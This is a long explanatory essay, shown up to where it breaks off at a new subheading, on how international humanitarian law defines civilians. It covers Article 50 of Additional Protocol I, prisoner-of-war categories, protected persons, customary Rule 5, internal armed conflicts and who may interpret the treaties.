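# Who decides who is a civilian in war: the parties, the enemy or the Geneva Conventions

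## What is a civilian in the law of war, and what depends on the label?

International humanitarian law is the body of treaty and customary rules on conduct in war. Treaties are written agreements between states. Customary law is unwritten and develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. Americans mostly call these rules the law of war, as Richard noted in *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* (2019). They are also called the law of armed conflict. The best-known treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which cover the wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners of war and civilians. All states belong to them. A diplomatic conference added two Protocols in 1977, and most states, though not the United States, have joined them.

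The basic rule, the principle of distinction, is that a warring party (a state or organised armed group in an armed conflict) must distinguish civilians from combatants. It may aim its attacks only at people who are fighting or whose job is to fight, and at military objectives such as barracks and ammunition stores. Combatants are members of a state's armed forces, other than medical staff and chaplains. They may lawfully fight, and the enemy may lawfully attack them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets humanitarian law but cannot legislate, derives the principle from the older axiom that the only acceptable aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military potential. The ICRC reasons in its online casebook that the law must therefore define who belongs to that potential.

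Lawyers sort armed conflicts into two kinds, and the definition of a civilian is much more settled in one than in the other. An international armed conflict is a war between states, including occupation. A non-international armed conflict is between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups. Where the law draws the line between the two is partly a political choice. Article 1(4) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, classes as international a war that a people fights against colonial domination, alien occupation or a racist regime (ICRC, *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 2010).

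In a non-international armed conflict, nobody has the legal status of combatant. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law attributes this to the difficulty of telling who belongs to an opposition group, while the ICRC says that states do not want to give anyone a right to fight government forces. The ICRC's explanation seems better. Governments attack people as members of armed groups despite the difficulty of identifying them, but refuse them the legal privilege that goes with being a soldier.

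The law has no combatant status in non-international armed conflicts, so the boundary of the civilian category is unclear. The ICRC defines a civilian in these conflicts as anyone who belongs to neither the state's armed forces nor an organised armed group. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law treats members of such groups, by default, as civilians who are taking part in hostilities. No treaty settles the disagreement, because the written definition of a civilian, in Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, covers only international armed conflicts.

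### What the label decides

The first consequence of civilian status is immunity from attack. Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, provides that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Under Article 51(3), they keep this protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A civilian who fires a rifle at soldiers loses the protection for as long as the participation lasts, but remains a civilian throughout. Status and protection are easy to confuse. The Practical Guide's entry on combatants says that the civilian temporarily loses civilian status, while its entry on civilians correctly says that only the protection lapses.

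A soldier does not have a civilian's protection from attack. The enemy may attack him even when he is asleep, retreating or on a training course, until he surrenders, falls into enemy hands or is too badly hurt to keep fighting.

The label also determines whose deaths an attacker must weigh. The proportionality rule forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The calculation leaves out soldiers' deaths and, as The Practical Guide points out, those of civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities at the time. The ICRC lists proportionality among the rules that are much the same in international and non-international armed conflicts.

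Suppose a commander plans to destroy an ammunition depot with twelve people inside. If all twelve are soldiers, the commander has no civilian lives to weigh against the military advantage. If eight are soldiers and four are civilian electricians, the commander must weigh four lives. If an intelligence officer then reclassifies the electricians as fighters, there are again no civilian lives to weigh, although the bomb, the building and the people are the same. A wrong label can therefore expose the mislabeled person to attack and also make a strike on somebody else look lawful.

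The rules on capture differ between international and non-international armed conflicts. In an international armed conflict, a captured combatant becomes a prisoner of war under the Third Geneva Convention. His captors may hold him without charge until the fighting ends, to keep him out of the war. A civilian in enemy hands normally comes under the Fourth Geneva Convention, which allows internment only for imperative reasons of security. Prisoner-of-war status does not exist in non-international armed conflict, so a captured rebel depends on more basic guarantees of humane treatment and fair trial.

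Whether a person can be prosecuted for fighting also depends on the label. A combatant who kills an enemy soldier in battle has committed no crime by doing so, and the enemy may try him only for war crimes and other international crimes. A civilian who does the same thing can be tried for murder under ordinary domestic law. A person is therefore better off being classed as a civilian during a bombardment, but as a combatant if captured and accused of shooting at soldiers. The enemy has the opposite interest in each case.

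### Why the 1949 Conventions had no general definition

The Fourth Geneva Convention has "civilian persons" in its title but does not define the term. The omission is understandable because two bodies of rules had developed alongside each other. Hague law, named after the conventions of 1899 and 1907, dealt with the conduct of hostilities, including weapons, bombardment and ruses. Geneva law dealt with people whom war had put in someone else's power. According to The Practical Guide, the main treaties before 1949 protected civilians only indirectly, by requiring armies to attack only military objectives and soldiers to wear uniform.

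The Fourth Convention belongs to the Geneva side. It grew out of a 1934 draft on civilians of enemy nationality, which states had not yet adopted when the Second World War intervened. The drafters of 1949 had deportation, hostage-taking and internment camps fresh in mind. Rules against those abuses depend mainly on a person's nationality and whose power he or she is in, so they can work without a general definition of a civilian. Part II of the Convention also provides some general protections, including for hospitals and children, but it covers the whole population of the countries at war and so needs no such definition either. The Convention offered little help to a bomber crew, which does have to distinguish civilians from people it may attack.

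Pressure for a new treaty came from decolonisation and the Vietnam War. The ICRC's *The 1977 Protocols* singles out the mass bombardment, torture and summary executions in Vietnam. Government experts met in two sessions, in 1971 and 1972, after which the ICRC drafted the complete text of two Protocols (Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann, *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, 1987). States negotiated the drafts over four annual sessions and adopted the Protocols on 8 June 1977.

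Additional Protocol I joined the two older bodies of rules. It expressly forbade attacks on civilians, so it had to define who they were. *Draft additional protocols*, the ICRC's October 1973 commentary on its own draft, explains that the Fourth Convention protects people against the arbitrary authority of a warring party, while the new articles were meant to protect them against the effects of hostilities. That purpose justified "as wide as possible a definition".

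States' views on how broadly to define combatants reflected their interests as well as their principles. According to the ICRC, powerful and well-equipped states wanted a strict definition limited to clearly identified combatants. Weaker states wanted to keep the option of drawing on people outside that definition, and of fighting on after the enemy had taken their territory, which is practically impossible for fighters who must identify themselves at all times. The final text reflects both positions.

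### Article 50, piece by piece

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as any person who does not belong to the categories in Article 4A(1), (2), (3) and (6) of the Third Geneva Convention or Article 43 of the Protocol. Article 4A lists people who become prisoners of war when the enemy captures them, and the drafters of the 1977 Protocol reused part of that list for targeting.

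These are the people whom the definition leaves out:

- Article 4A(1): members of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, together with any militias or volunteer corps that form part of those forces.
- Article 4A(2): members of other militias and volunteer corps that belong to a party, organised resistance movements among them. The group must have a commander responsible for his subordinates, wear a fixed sign recognisable at a distance, carry arms openly and respect the laws and customs of war.
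- Article 4A(3): members of regular forces who owe allegiance to a government or authority that their captor does not recognise. The standard example is General de Gaulle's Free French.
- Article 4A(6): the *levée en masse*, a spontaneous rising. It covers inhabitants of territory not yet under occupation who take up arms as the invader approaches, with no time to form regular units, as long as they carry their arms openly and respect the laws and customs of war.
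- Article 43(1): all organised armed forces, groups and units under a command responsible to a party for the conduct of its subordinates, whether or not the enemy recognises that party's government. The force must have an internal disciplinary system that enforces the law of war.

Article 43 covers nearly everyone in the first three entries, so the ICRC can define a civilian much more briefly, as anyone in an international armed conflict who neither belongs to the armed forces nor takes part in a *levée en masse*.

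Under Article 43(2), members of the armed forces are combatants, with a right to take a direct part in hostilities, except for medical staff and chaplains. An army surgeon is therefore not a combatant, but she is not a civilian either, because Article 50 excludes everyone who belongs to the armed forces. The ICRC's teaching table uses a popular simplification that defines civilians as all persons other than combatants, which would make her a civilian. The difference matters little in practice, because separate rules protect medical and religious personnel from attack.

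A large merit of defining civilians by exclusion is that nobody can fall between the categories. The law does not have to list children, pensioners, bankers or prison guards, and an attacker who wants to call someone a legitimate target must name the category that takes that person out of civilian status. The Practical Guide relies on this point when it rejects the "unlawful combatant", a third category that some states have used for people who fight without the right to do so. It argues that inventing a third category creates the legal void that the category is supposed to fill.

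This definition puts very different people in the same category. Someone who lays roadside bombs on his own initiative is a civilian, and so is a neighbour who has never touched a weapon; only the exception for direct participation separates them. The ICRC acknowledges that if everyone who is not a combatant is a civilian, then in many wars between unequal sides "the enemy consists exclusively of civilians". This is a real objection, and it is strongest in wars against armed groups, where the written definition does not apply anyway. In a war between two states with armies, most of the fighters belong to an organisation that Article 43 describes, so they are not civilians.

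Article 50 has three further provisions. Under the second sentence of paragraph 1 (the doubt rule), anyone whose status is in doubt must be considered a civilian. Paragraph 2 defines the civilian population as all persons who are civilians. Under paragraph 3, the presence of some non-civilians does not deprive a population of its civilian character. A sergeant on leave who visits a market can still be attacked, but his presence does not make the market a target, and an attacker must weigh the deaths of the shoppers. The ICRC's 1973 commentary justified paragraph 3 on the ground that some soldiers will always mingle with civilians. It was referring to individual soldiers, and treated whole contingents of troops moving through a peaceful population as a separate problem for the rules on precautions in attack.

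### Six people

The table applies the definition to six people in an international armed conflict, on the assumption that both states have joined Additional Protocol I.

| Person | Civilian? | May the enemy aim at this person? | Does the death count in proportionality? | On capture | Trial merely for fighting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscript | No | Yes | No | Prisoner of war | No |
| Army cook in uniform | No | Yes | No | Prisoner of war | No |
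| Munitions worker | Yes | No | Yes | Civilian | Yes, if he fights |
| Accredited war correspondent | Yes | No | Yes | Prisoner of war | Yes, if he fights |
| Villager in a spontaneous rising against invaders | No | Yes | No | Prisoner of war | No |
| Resistance fighter in an organised movement | No | Yes | No | Prisoner of war, if he carries arms openly when required | No, on the same condition |

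Conscripts are clearly not civilians, because they are members of the armed forces under Article 4A(1) and Article 43. The test is membership, so a conscript's willingness to serve and skill with a weapon don't affect his status.

A cook who is a member of the armed forces is also a combatant, which many people find harder to accept. Under Article 3 of the old Hague Regulations, which Diakonia's *Who is protected by IHL?* quotes, armed forces could consist of combatants and non-combatants, so a cook could fall into the second group. Article 43(2) of Additional Protocol I makes every member a combatant except medical staff and chaplains, and The Practical Guide reports the same result for customary law, in Rule 3 of the ICRC's 2005 study. A caterer hired by the army accompanies the armed forces without being a member, so he is a civilian. The enemy may therefore target the cook but not the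 caterer, even if both do the same work in the same kitchen.

The munitions worker is a civilian, although he probably does more for the war effort than the cook. During the era of the world wars, some lawyers wanted an intermediate class of "quasi-combatants" for people like him, but Article 50 does not include one. He could still lose protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. The Practical Guide says firmly that indirect support does not have that effect, and the usual example of such support is filling shells in a factory far from the front. The factory itself is a military objective, however, and the 1973 commentary acknowledged that civilians inside or next to such objectives risk incidental harm. The enemy may bomb the plant during his shift if the expected civilian deaths, his included, are not excessive, but it may not bomb his house on the ground that he is there.

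Some civilians, including authorised war correspondents, become prisoners of war on capture. Article 4A lists six groups of prisoners of war, and Article 50 excludes only four of them from civilian status. The first of the remaining two, in Article 4A(4), is people who accompany the armed forces without belonging to them, including supply contractors, labour units, civilian members of military aircrews, and correspondents who carry an identity card and the army's authorisation. The second, in Article 4A(5), is the crews of merchant ships and civil aircraft.

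The enemy therefore may not shoot at a correspondent with a front-line brigade, but if it captures him, it may hold him with the soldiers until the war is over. Being a prisoner of war does not make him a combatant or a fair target. Article 4A determines who gets a prisoner's treatment, and the people it covers are only partly the same as those whom the enemy may attack under Article 50.

The villager, by contrast, has no army, uniform or commander, yet he is not a civilian. Article 4A(6) gives him the rights of a prisoner of war if he is captured, and Article 50 takes away a civilian's immunity from attack. This result depends on several conditions. If the invaders have already occupied his village, or if he hides his rifle under a coat, Article 4A(6) does not apply and he is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. He is then immune from attack when he is not participating, but if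 captured he can be prosecuted for having fought.

The drafters had the most trouble with the resistance fighter, and the treaty's wording matters more for him than for any of the others. The 1973 draft referred to a narrow article on organised resistance movements rather than to a general definition of armed forces. The article required these movements to be under responsible command, distinguish themselves from civilians in their operations, and fight in accordance with the Conventions and the Protocol. Members of a movement that failed these conditions were classed as civilians who had committed hostile acts, which the ICRC openly accepted in its commentary.

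That outcome makes some sense for a prisoner, because he forfeits a privilege when his movement breaks the rules attached to it. It is perverse for targeting, because a movement that hid among the population would have gained an immunity between its attacks that uniformed soldiers never enjoy. The final text avoids most of the problem by changing the cross-reference. Under Article 43, a fighter belongs to the armed forces if his group is organised and answers to a warring party. A separate provision, Article 44(3), requires him to distinguish himself from civilians. In situations where he cannot, it is enough that he carries his arms openly during each engagement and while visible to the enemy in the deployment before an attack. If he fails to do even this, he forfeits prisoner-of-war status but must still receive equivalent protections.

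Every Casualty's *Victim status*, a plain-language summary of Article 50, excludes members of "any organised resistance movements" from the civilian category without further conditions. That is close to right under the Protocol, but it omits the required link to a warring party. An armed group that answers only to itself does not satisfy Article 43, however well organised it is. For a state outside the Protocol, the treaty text is still the four older conditions of Article 4A(2), so the same resistance fighter may have a different status depending on which treaties the two sides have joined.

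### "Protected persons" are a different group

Article 4 of the Fourth Geneva Convention contains a definition that readers often mistake for a definition of civilians. It covers people whom a conflict or occupation has put "in the hands of" a warring party or occupying power whose nationality they do not hold. The Convention calls them protected persons, and most of its detailed rules, on deportation, internment and humane treatment, apply to them alone. (Some writers use the phrase more loosely. Diakonia includes prisoners of war and the wounded, who are protected persons under the other Conventions.)

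A baker in a besieged city is a civilian under Article 50 from the first day, and the besiegers may not make her the object of attack. She is not yet a protected person, because she is in the hands of her own government. She becomes one when the city falls, without having done anything herself. Her neighbour, who holds the besieging state's citizenship, is also a civilian but does not become a protected person under the wording of Article 4. Citizens of neutral states living in a warring party's own territory are generally not protected persons either.

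Under the ICRC's updated Commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, someone whom the enemy could lawfully have shot an hour earlier can have the Convention's full protection once in custody. A person who fights without any right to fight is still a protected person if they meet the nationality test. The United States argued for a time that "unlawful combatants" were neither civilians nor lawful combatants, and that the Geneva Conventions therefore did not protect them. *Protecting civilians in good faith* (Henckaerts, 2025) presents the Commentary as the product of five years of research and consultation. *Closing Loopholes Across Time* (Just Security, 2026) finds its reading convincing but incomplete, since the Commentary is less clear about a fighter who has actually joined an organised armed group.

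A second dispute is over whether protected status depends on where a person is. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* limits protected persons to those in occupied territory or a warring party's home territory. On this reading, people whom an advancing army seizes before any occupation exists are not protected persons, and the army could claim it is free to move them to a third country. The ICRC's Commentary rejects the limit because Article 4(1) does not mention territory. The ICRC has the stronger argument on the wording. However, Just Security points out that several of the Convention's most important parts apply only in particular territories, so it can be unclear which protections a protected person has.

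The ICRC's 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol distinguished the people whom Article 4 covers from those whom the law must protect against attack. It then equated the Protocol's civilians with the population in Article 13 of the Fourth Convention. That is not quite exact, because Article 13 refers to the whole population of the countries at war and some of the rules that follow it also cover wounded soldiers. The treaties therefore classify the same people in at least three ways, to determine who is protected against attack, who has prisoner-of-war status and who is protected in enemy hands.

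### Writing, applying and reviewing

The question of who decides who is a civilian is ambiguous, because three different powers are at work.

States wrote the definition at the conference of 1974–1977, with the ICRC as drafter. By replacing a reference to one article with a reference to another, the delegates changed whether resistance fighters, as a class, counted as civilians. No soldier or judge had any part in that change. States can also shape the definition through practice, since customary law grows out of what they do and accept as law.

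In combat, the attacker decides whether a particular person meets the definition of a civilian, usually with poor information and little time. The person's own side also influences the answer, because armies enlist people, issue uniforms and sign correspondents' identity cards, and a government can incorporate its police into its armed forces. After a capture, the detaining party decides again, for a different purpose and under a different article.

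Reviewing is the power to check that decision and declare it wrong. A court, a commission of inquiry or the attacker's own superiors may hold this power. A party can accept the written definition without reservation and still misapply it repeatedly. Two armies can also apply their rules carefully and reach opposite results because they are working from different texts. A complaint that an army "ignores the Geneva Conventions" can refer to either problem, and misapplying a definition requires a different remedy from using a different text.

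The timing of review also differs between prisoners and targets. Under Article 45 of Additional Protocol I, a person who has taken part in hostilities and falls into enemy hands is presumed to be a prisoner of war, and if there is doubt, he must be treated as one until a competent tribunal determines his status. A captor's mistake can therefore be corrected while the prisoner is still alive. Before an air strike, the attacker's own staff decide the target's status without a tribunal, and any outside review comes after the strike.

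## Which states and armed groups are bound by the treaty definition, and who may interpret it?

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and fewer states have joined Additional Protocol I, which defines a civilian, than the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Wikipedia's *List of parties to the Geneva Conventions* gives 175 parties to the Protocol and 196 to the Conventions. The entries in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* also come to 175 as of July 2026, with no withdrawals. The ICRC (2024) had counted 174 a year before Andorra, the latest state to join, did so in June 2025.

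The 21 states outside the Protocol include several with a long record of fighting. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it on 12 December 1977 but never ratified it, so they are not parties. President Reagan decided against ratification in 1987, mainly because he objected to the standing the Protocol would give irregular fighters. Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Azerbaijan, Indonesia, Myanmar, Somalia and Sri Lanka are also outside the Protocol. Few states outside it explain their position at the United Nations, whose legal committee discussed the Protocols again in October 2026. Of the 26 states whose submissions appear in the United Nations' *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2026), only Azerbaijan has not joined Additional Protocol I.

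The Protocol governs a war between two states only if both have joined it, or if the one that hasn't joined agrees to apply it and does so. Russia and Ukraine are both parties, so Article 50 applies between them as treaty law. It did not apply as treaty law when India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, or when Israel and Iran fought in June 2025, because none of the four had joined. In a speech to the UN legal committee, the ICRC complained that states outside the Protocols "create doubt as to what the common rules are". The doubt is mostly about the details of the definition, because unwritten law contains many of the same rules.

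### How custom binds states outside the Protocol

Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty that contains the same rule. It has two elements, state practice and the legal belief behind it (*opinio juris*). Jean-Marie Henckaerts, who led the ICRC's research on custom, explains in *Customary law* (International Review of the Red Cross, 2005) that the practice must be virtually uniform, extensive and representative, although no fixed number of states is required.

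Violations do not necessarily undermine a customary rule. Suppose an air force bombs a crowded market and its government then claims that the target was a barracks. By offering that excuse, the government accepts that bombing a market would have been unlawful. To change the rule, it would have to claim openly that it was entitled to bomb the market, and enough other states would have to accept that claim.

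A state that objected while a rule was forming, and has kept objecting since, may be exempt from it as a "persistent objector". Henckaerts and his colleagues took no position on whether this exception exists in humanitarian law. A state that objects only after the rule has formed is bound whether or not the exception exists.

When nearly every state has joined a treaty, it is hard to tell whether an army spares civilians because of the treaty or because it also feels bound by custom. The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law* (1995) acknowledged this difficulty for the Geneva Conventions, which then had 185 parties. Additional Protocol I had 137, and the ICRC thought it wrong to determine custom from the behaviour of the 54 states outside it. But if the practice of the parties counts towards custom, their compliance with a treaty may help create a rule that also binds states that refused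 to join.

### Rule 5 and the American objections

In December 1995, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings states together with the Red Cross movement, asked the ICRC to report on customary humanitarian law. The researchers reviewed the practice of 47 countries and material from international courts and organisations. Their 2005 study identifies 161 rules. Maritano (2025), in *Twenty years on*, notes that a free public database followed five years later.

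Rule 5 defines civilians as "persons who are not members of the armed forces." Its second sentence, on the civilian population, matches Article 50(2). Henckaerts' *Study on customary international humanitarian law* lists Rule 5 as applying in both international and non-international armed conflicts. For international armed conflicts, the evidence includes Article 50, to which the researchers found no reservations, and many military manuals, some from states that had not joined the Protocol. The researchers also cite the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which defined civilians in similar terms.

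Rule 5 depends on the meaning of "armed forces", which Rule 4 defines for international armed conflicts in terms close to Article 43 of the Protocol. If both rules are customary law, the United States and Iran are bound by nearly the same basic definition as the Protocol's 175 parties. The customary definition lacks the presumption of civilian status in case of doubt, because the researchers did not find that this presumption had become customary.

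John Bellinger, legal adviser at the State Department, and William Haynes, general counsel at the Defense Department, set out the US government's objections in the International Review of the Red Cross in June 2007. Henckaerts replied in the same issue, and the ICRC reproduces extracts from both articles in its casebook.

| US objection | Henckaerts' reply |
|---|---|
| Many rules rest on too little practice. | There is no mathematical threshold, and some subjects arise less often than others. States discuss targeting constantly. |
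| The study relies too much on manuals and too little on what armies do in combat. | The researchers did collect combat practice. But only the legal reaction to an act shows whether states regard it as lawful or as a violation. |
| States vote for UN resolutions for reasons that have nothing to do with law. | The researchers considered each resolution's content and support, always together with other practice. |
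| Statements by the ICRC and private organisations carry undue weight. | ICRC statements only reinforced conclusions reached on other grounds. Those of private organisations carried no weight. |
| The study gives too little weight to contrary practice by states outside the treaties. | That practice is the reason why several of the Protocol's rules, including the presumption of civilian status, are not on the list. |
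| States with more experience of war have contributed more and better practice. | The study recognises their contribution. Whether their practice should count for more is a separate question. |
| The study infers legal belief from practice. | The researchers examined both elements for every rule, although the published commentaries usually do not set out the two analyses separately. |

Henckaerts has the better argument about combat practice, because if battlefield conduct alone made law, armies could abolish the protection of civilians by attacking them often enough. The Americans have a stronger point about legal belief, because readers cannot check the authors' unpublished analysis. They are also right that when a party to the Protocol repeats Article 50 in its manual, this is weak evidence of what it thinks non-parties must do.

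This criticism does not amount to an American rejection of Rule 5. Bellinger and Haynes illustrated it with four other rules, on relief workers, environmental damage, exploding bullets and universal jurisdiction. They also accepted that a significant number of the study's rules apply in wars between states. Henckaerts argued that the United States had separately endorsed the principle of distinction by joining a 1996 treaty on mines and booby-traps. But that treaty also uses the word "civilian" without defining it, so joining it shows that the United States accepts civilian immunity but does little to settle who qualifies for it.

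The two sides are furthest apart on non-international armed conflicts. The United States had long said it would apply the rules in its manuals in every kind of conflict, but Bellinger and Haynes described this as policy rather than a legal duty. Henckaerts agreed, and replied that the study never cites American manuals to support rules for those conflicts. A government can withdraw a policy when it becomes inconvenient, but to change a customary rule it would have to persuade other states.

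The question of whose practice counts is still open. About fifty participants met at Ruhr University Bochum in September 2025 to reconsider the study. Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung (2025), a German foundation for peace research, records sessions on how to weight the practice of "specially affected" states, the role of the Global South and the risks of revising the study. The phrase "specially affected" comes from the International Court of Justice, and powerful states have an interest in reading it to mean states that fight often. But for a rule on who may be bombed, a country that has been bombed repeatedly seems at least as affected as the country that bombed it.

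### The missing definition for internal wars

Neither of the two main treaty texts for non-international armed conflicts defines a civilian. Common Article 3, so called because it is identical in all four Geneva Conventions, protects people who take no active part in hostilities, including members of armed forces who have laid down their arms and fighters who are out of action through sickness, wounds or detention. It can apply without a definition of a civilian because protection depends on whether a person is taking an active part in hostilities. The article forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking and sentences without a proper trial.

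Additional Protocol II, also adopted in 1977, adds an express ban on attacking civilians, and its Article 13 makes the same exception for direct participation as Additional Protocol I. Protocol II has 170 parties but applies to relatively few wars. One side must be a government that has joined, so the Protocol does not cover fighting solely between rebel groups. The government's opponents must also control enough territory to carry out sustained operations and to implement the Protocol. Henckaerts counts 15 substantive articles in Protocol II, compared with more than 80 in Additional Protocol I.

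The Protocol nearly included a definition of civilians. The ICRC's draft treated anyone who was not a member of the armed forces as a civilian. A committee of the diplomatic conference added "or of an organized armed group" after "armed forces" and adopted the definition by consensus. Meanwhile, many governments were losing patience with the length of the draft and feared that it would give rebels recognition or invite foreign interference. In the last weeks of the conference, Pakistan's delegation proposed a much shorter text to save the Protocol. The delegates cut the definition along with other provisions.

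The delegates removed the definition as part of a general simplification, so its removal does not prove that they regarded rebel fighters as civilians. Governments cannot rely on the committee's wording as law either, because the conference did not adopt it. Customary law does not settle the question. Rule 5 covers internal wars and excludes members of "the armed forces" from civilian status, but Rule 4, which defines armed forces, applies only to wars between states. *Customary International Humanitarian Law*, the study that sets out these rules, describes state practice as unclear on whether members of armed opposition groups are civilians.

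The treaty text gives some support to those who put fighters in a separate category from civilians. Common Article 3 addresses every party to the conflict and mentions "armed forces" without limiting them to the government's. Additional Protocol II mentions "organized armed groups" in Article 1 and protects "civilians" in Article 13, which suggests that they are different people. Another argument is that both sides should be treated equally. Like the resistance fighters in the 1973 draft, a rebel who counted as a civilian would be immune from attack between his own attacks, while government soldiers would not. A government is unlikely to accept a rule that gives its enemy this advantage.

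Those who regard fighters as civilians taking part in hostilities worry more about mistaken identity. Armed groups rarely publish membership lists, and their members often wear ordinary clothes. A soldier can see somebody fire a mortar, but attackers usually have to infer membership from informants, phone records or family ties. A man wrongly classed as a member can be attacked at any time, even when he is doing nothing hostile. The equality argument is also incomplete, because a government may prosecute captured rebels for fighting but does not prosecute its own soldiers for it.

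The treaty wording better supports treating members of armed groups as a separate category from civilians. This reading also fits large rebel armies that hold territory and have barracks and ranks. It is much less convincing for a loose network whose "members" the attacker has identified by association, and its supporters need a strict membership test to keep the category from including the civilian population. The ICRC proposed one in 2009, based on a person's lasting function in the group.

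### Why armed groups are bound by treaties they never signed

Only states can join the Geneva Conventions, and rebels had no vote on them. Common Article 3 nevertheless binds "each Party to the conflict", and states have long accepted that this includes the non-state party. That shows what states intended, but it does not explain how an agreement between governments can create duties for people who reject those governments. Lawyers have offered several explanations.

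The oldest explanation for why a treaty binds armed groups is that a state legislates for everyone in its territory. When it ratifies a treaty, it binds the people under its jurisdiction, including those who later take up arms against it. This explanation covers every resident, whether the group consents or not. Its weakness is that the rebels' duties then come from the authority of the government they are trying to overthrow, and they may well reject its treaties along with its other laws. The explanation is also hard to apply to foreign fighters who operate across several borders.

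Another approach bases a group's obligations on what it does. An organisation that governs territory, collects taxes and claims to speak for a population has taken on some of the functions of a state, and should take on the corresponding obligations. This fits Additional Protocol II reasonably well, because the Protocol applies only where the group controls territory. It is less useful for Common Article 3, which also applies to organised groups that hold no territory.

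When the ICRC published the study in 2005, it stated that customary law in internal conflicts binds all parties, including rebel groups, so both sides have the same rules whatever treaties the government has ratified. Armed groups have almost no part in making those rules, which only states, including the government they are fighting, can develop. Henckaerts explains that armed groups' codes of conduct and promises are not state practice and that their legal significance is unclear, so the researchers did not use them to prove that any rule exists.

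A group can also accept obligations voluntarily. Common Article 3 encourages the parties to bring other parts of the Conventions into force by special agreement. Under Article 96(3) of Additional Protocol I, a movement fighting a war of liberation of the kind described in Article 1(4) can undertake to apply the Conventions and the Protocol. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, did so in 2015 for its conflict with Morocco. Consent is useful because a commander is more likely to enforce rules that his own organisation has adopted. But if consent were the only basis for obligation, a group that refused to accept the rules would be legally free to massacre villagers.

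Customary law is the most satisfactory general basis for binding armed groups, and a group's own commitments can supplement it. But none of the explanations for why groups are bound supplies the missing definition of a civilian. A rebel group may be bound to spare civilians while its members and the government disagree about whether a village militia or an off-duty fighter counts as civilian.

### Each state reads the treaty for itself

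A government can adopt its own interpretation of Article 50 without anyone's permission. Neither the Geneva Conventions nor the Protocol gives a court general authority to settle disputes about their meaning. A defence ministry decides what the words require, writes that into its instructions and trains soldiers to follow them. Objections from other governments do not automatically override its interpretation.

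Some states declared their interpretations when they joined the treaty, and the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces these declarations. Argentina stated that Article 43, which defines the armed forces, does not remove the distinction between permanent regular forces and the resistance movements in the Third Geneva Convention. Irregular fighters must carry their arms openly while they are visible to the enemy, and Australia interprets "visible" to include fighters the enemy can see only through binoculars or infrared equipment. That reading makes prisoner-of-war status easier to lose. Other declarations concern what a commander must do when in doubt.

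The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 limits this freedom. Article 26 requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. Article 31 requires them to interpret treaties in good faith too, giving the words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Article 32 allows them to consult the drafting history to confirm a meaning, or to find one when the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. The United States signed the Vienna Convention but has not ratified it, and Israel and India have not joined, but its main rules of interpretation are widely accepted as customary law.

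Article 27 adds that a state may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Suppose a parliament passes a statute declaring every man of military age in a besieged province a member of the enemy's armed forces. The statute may give the army a complete defence in the country's own courts, but not under Article 50, because a man's age and sex do not make him a member of an organised force under responsible command.

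Good faith easily rules out that reading, but it is less useful when both sides have a respectable argument, as they do about the fighters of armed groups. The Vienna rules exclude some answers but sometimes leave more than one. An interpreter can honestly conclude that the purpose of protecting civilians requires a broad definition, or that a broad definition weakens the distinction on which their protection depends.

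### How much weight commentaries, manuals and court rulings carry

ICRC commentaries have great practical influence but do not bind states. States have given the ICRC a mandate to work for the faithful application of humanitarian law, but not the power to issue authoritative interpretations of it. The ICRC updated its commentary on the Third Geneva Convention in 2020 and on the Fourth in 2025. The 2020 update matters for Article 50 because that article refers to Article 4A of the Third Convention. Both updates record diverging views as well as the ICRC's own, so a reader can see where states disagree. A government that rejects the ICRC's reading needs a better argument about the treaty, since it is not enough to point out that the ICRC isn't a legislature.

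A military manual has authority over the soldiers it is addressed to. Internationally, it is at most evidence of how one state understands its obligations. Bellinger and Haynes pointed out that some publications cited in the customary law study carry disclaimers that they do not necessarily represent the government's position. Manuals matter much more when those of many states agree, because Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about a treaty's meaning. One army's unusual definition of a civilian cannot establish such an agreement, however often the army uses it.

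The legal effect of a ruling depends on which court issued it. A national court can bind its own government, and its judgments also count as state practice because the court is an organ of the state. The judgments of international courts do not count as state practice, but Henckaerts regards their findings that a customary rule exists as persuasive evidence, and such findings can influence what states do next. A judgment of the International Court of Justice formally binds only the states in that case.

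States can also clarify the law together without a new treaty. In 2024 Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan, South Africa and the ICRC launched an initiative to strengthen political support for humanitarian law. More than 130 states took part in its first year of consultations, and the ICRC's *States call for good faith interpretation of international humanitarian law* describes protective interpretation as their common theme. The ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) reports that participation had passed 160 states by November 2026. The resulting guidelines advise armed forces on how to refer to the enemy and to civilians, according to Arab News' *Red Cross chief urges international law respect amid rampant abuses*. At the meeting in Geneva, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned that states were using the rules to justify violations.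 "We don't need stricter rules," she said, asking states to apply the existing ones in good faith. The guidelines are not a treaty, but if enough states write them into their manuals and follow them, that conduct could eventually count as practice in interpreting a treaty.

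## How far can a warring party decide who its own civilians are?

Members of the armed forces are not civilians, but international law largely lets each state decide who is a member. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I describes the kind of organisation that counts as an armed force but sets no enlistment procedure, minimum term of service or form of discharge. States set those in their own statutes, so a parliament that extends conscription or raises a new militia can, without the enemy's agreement, enlarge the group of people whom the enemy may lawfully attack.

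### Joining and leaving the armed forces

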